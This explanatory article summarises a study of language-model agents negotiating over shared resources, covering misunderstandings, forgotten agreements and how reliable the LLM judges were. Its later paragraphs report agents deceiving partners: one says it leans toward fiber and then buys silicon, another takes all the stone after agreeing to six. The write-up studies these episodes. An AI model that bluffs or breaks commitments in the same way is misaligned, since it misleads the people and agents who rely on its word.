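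Some pairs failed because the same name meant different things to each agent. Both agents' projects were called project_a, project_b and project_c, but the contents differed. In one game, an agent insisted that project_c required two stone, and its partner replied that it required five gold and one wood. Both were right about their own project, but each took its own list to be the official one, and they never discovered the mistake.

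In 120 further games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, both agents saw all the project details from the start. Incompatible beliefs about the game fell from 37.5 to 1.0 percent of rounds, but broken agreements hardly changed (14.8 to 13.8 percent). Efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent, though the pairs reached the best possible total no more often than before.

In one exchange, an agreement fails even though both agents seem to have understood it. The pool has ten stone and ten wood. A's best project needs five stone and one wood, B's needs one stone and five wood, and each project earns 9 points per run.

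1. A suggests that they take five stone each. B works out that most of its stone would go to waste.
2. B proposes to take two stone and eight wood, leaving eight stone and two wood for A. Each could then run its best project once.
3. A accepts, repeats its own share back to B and buys exactly that.
4. B now has to buy. Its private reasoning starts again from its list of projects and works out that two stone and ten wood would pay for two runs, worth 18 points. It buys them.
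5. Together they have asked for twelve wood. Both get nothing.

Yao and colleagues call this proposer amnesia. They say that B's reasoning contains no reference to the agreement, which is slightly too strong, because B does assume that A took five to eight stone "as discussed". B remembered the discussion of stone but not of wood. By Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, step 3 should have been enough to establish a shared understanding, since A had given clear evidence that it understood. But an agent has to remember what was agreed until it acts on it, and B had forgotten part of it by the next step.

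Yao and colleagues list four ways in which pairs fail. This one is a failure to connect what an agent buys with what it said earlier, and the other three have less to do with the meaning of words.

In half of the games, the researchers erased one agent's memory after each round. GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash reached the best total 6 and 8 percentage points less often in those games, respectively. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly better without the shared history, possibly because it tended to use all of its messages, which let it work out a new plan each time.

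*Sticking to an early plan.* When the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated exactly the same purchases 29 percent of the time after a round that had gone tolerably but could have gone better. Memory raised the rate, which was 41 percent for pairs that kept their history and 16 percent for those that didn't. Revealing all the project details also raised it, from 23 to 47 percent in the pairing the researchers tested.

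Agents split resources equally and left points unclaimed in about 6 percent of rounds. In one game, an agent explained that six stone would let it run a project twice for 18 points, but agreed when its partner suggested five each as a middle ground.

Two agents could make the last two mistakes while understanding each other perfectly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same in a separate bargaining game over several issues. Agents that received information about the other side's preferences represented them accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. They responded to what the partner wanted without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. When agents had to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, single turns looked more strategic,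 but the final deals were no more efficient.

The figures for broken agreements come from language models that Yao and colleagues used as judges. The judge found a broken agreement in 41.7 percent of rounds where demand exceeded supply, compared with 7.4 percent of rounds that reached the best total. To check the judges, the researchers labeled 40 rounds by hand and calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

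A kappa of 1 means the judge's labels match the human labels perfectly, and 0 means they match no more often than chance. For broken agreements, kappa was 0.63. Given how often the judge and the humans each used that label, this implies that the judge flagged nine rounds, six of which matched the human labels. For successful repairs of a misunderstanding, kappa was only 0.30, which implies that the judge flagged 16 rounds and five matched. The judge's account of how pairs recover is therefore unreliable, and its count of broken agreements is rough. The objective results, such as how often demand exceeded supply, don't depend on the judge.

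The three models were not the strongest available when Yao and colleagues tested them, and newer ones are now much stronger. A better model would probably make the mistake seen in the wood and stone exchange less often, but confirming this would require running the game again. Copies of the same model had no special advantage when playing together. With strong conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached 80 percent efficiency together, compared with 64 and 68 percent when each played a copy of itself.

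It is even less clear whether the agents forgot their agreements or chose to break them. The judge's label covers both, because it applies whenever an agent publicly commits to a purchase, or hints at one strongly enough for its partner to rely on it, and then does something else without warning. In one example, an agent wrote in its private notes that its partner had lied in the previous round and couldn't be trusted. It told the partner that it was leaning toward fiber, then bought nine units of silicon. This might have been revenge, a bluff or a change of mind. The instructions may have encouraged bluffing, since their sample reply included the private thought "I should bluff."

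An agent's private reasoning doesn't always show whether it broke an agreement on purpose or by mistake. In another game, A offered to take six units of stone, and B agreed to take the other four and made its purchase. A then calculated that ten units would earn it 27 points, so it announced that it was taking all ten and told B to use "the remaining stone", although none would remain. Both got nothing. A's motive was plainly selfish, but its plan could only have worked if B had bought no stone, and B had just said that it would buy four. The episode is therefore partly a defection and partly a mistake.

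Yao and colleagues leave this problem to later work. Researchers could give both agents a prosocial reward. If agreements still collapsed, self-interest couldn't be the reason. They could also ask each agent to restate the deal in private just before it buys. An agent that states the terms correctly and then breaks them has not misunderstood its partner, though the reminder itself might prevent some failures.
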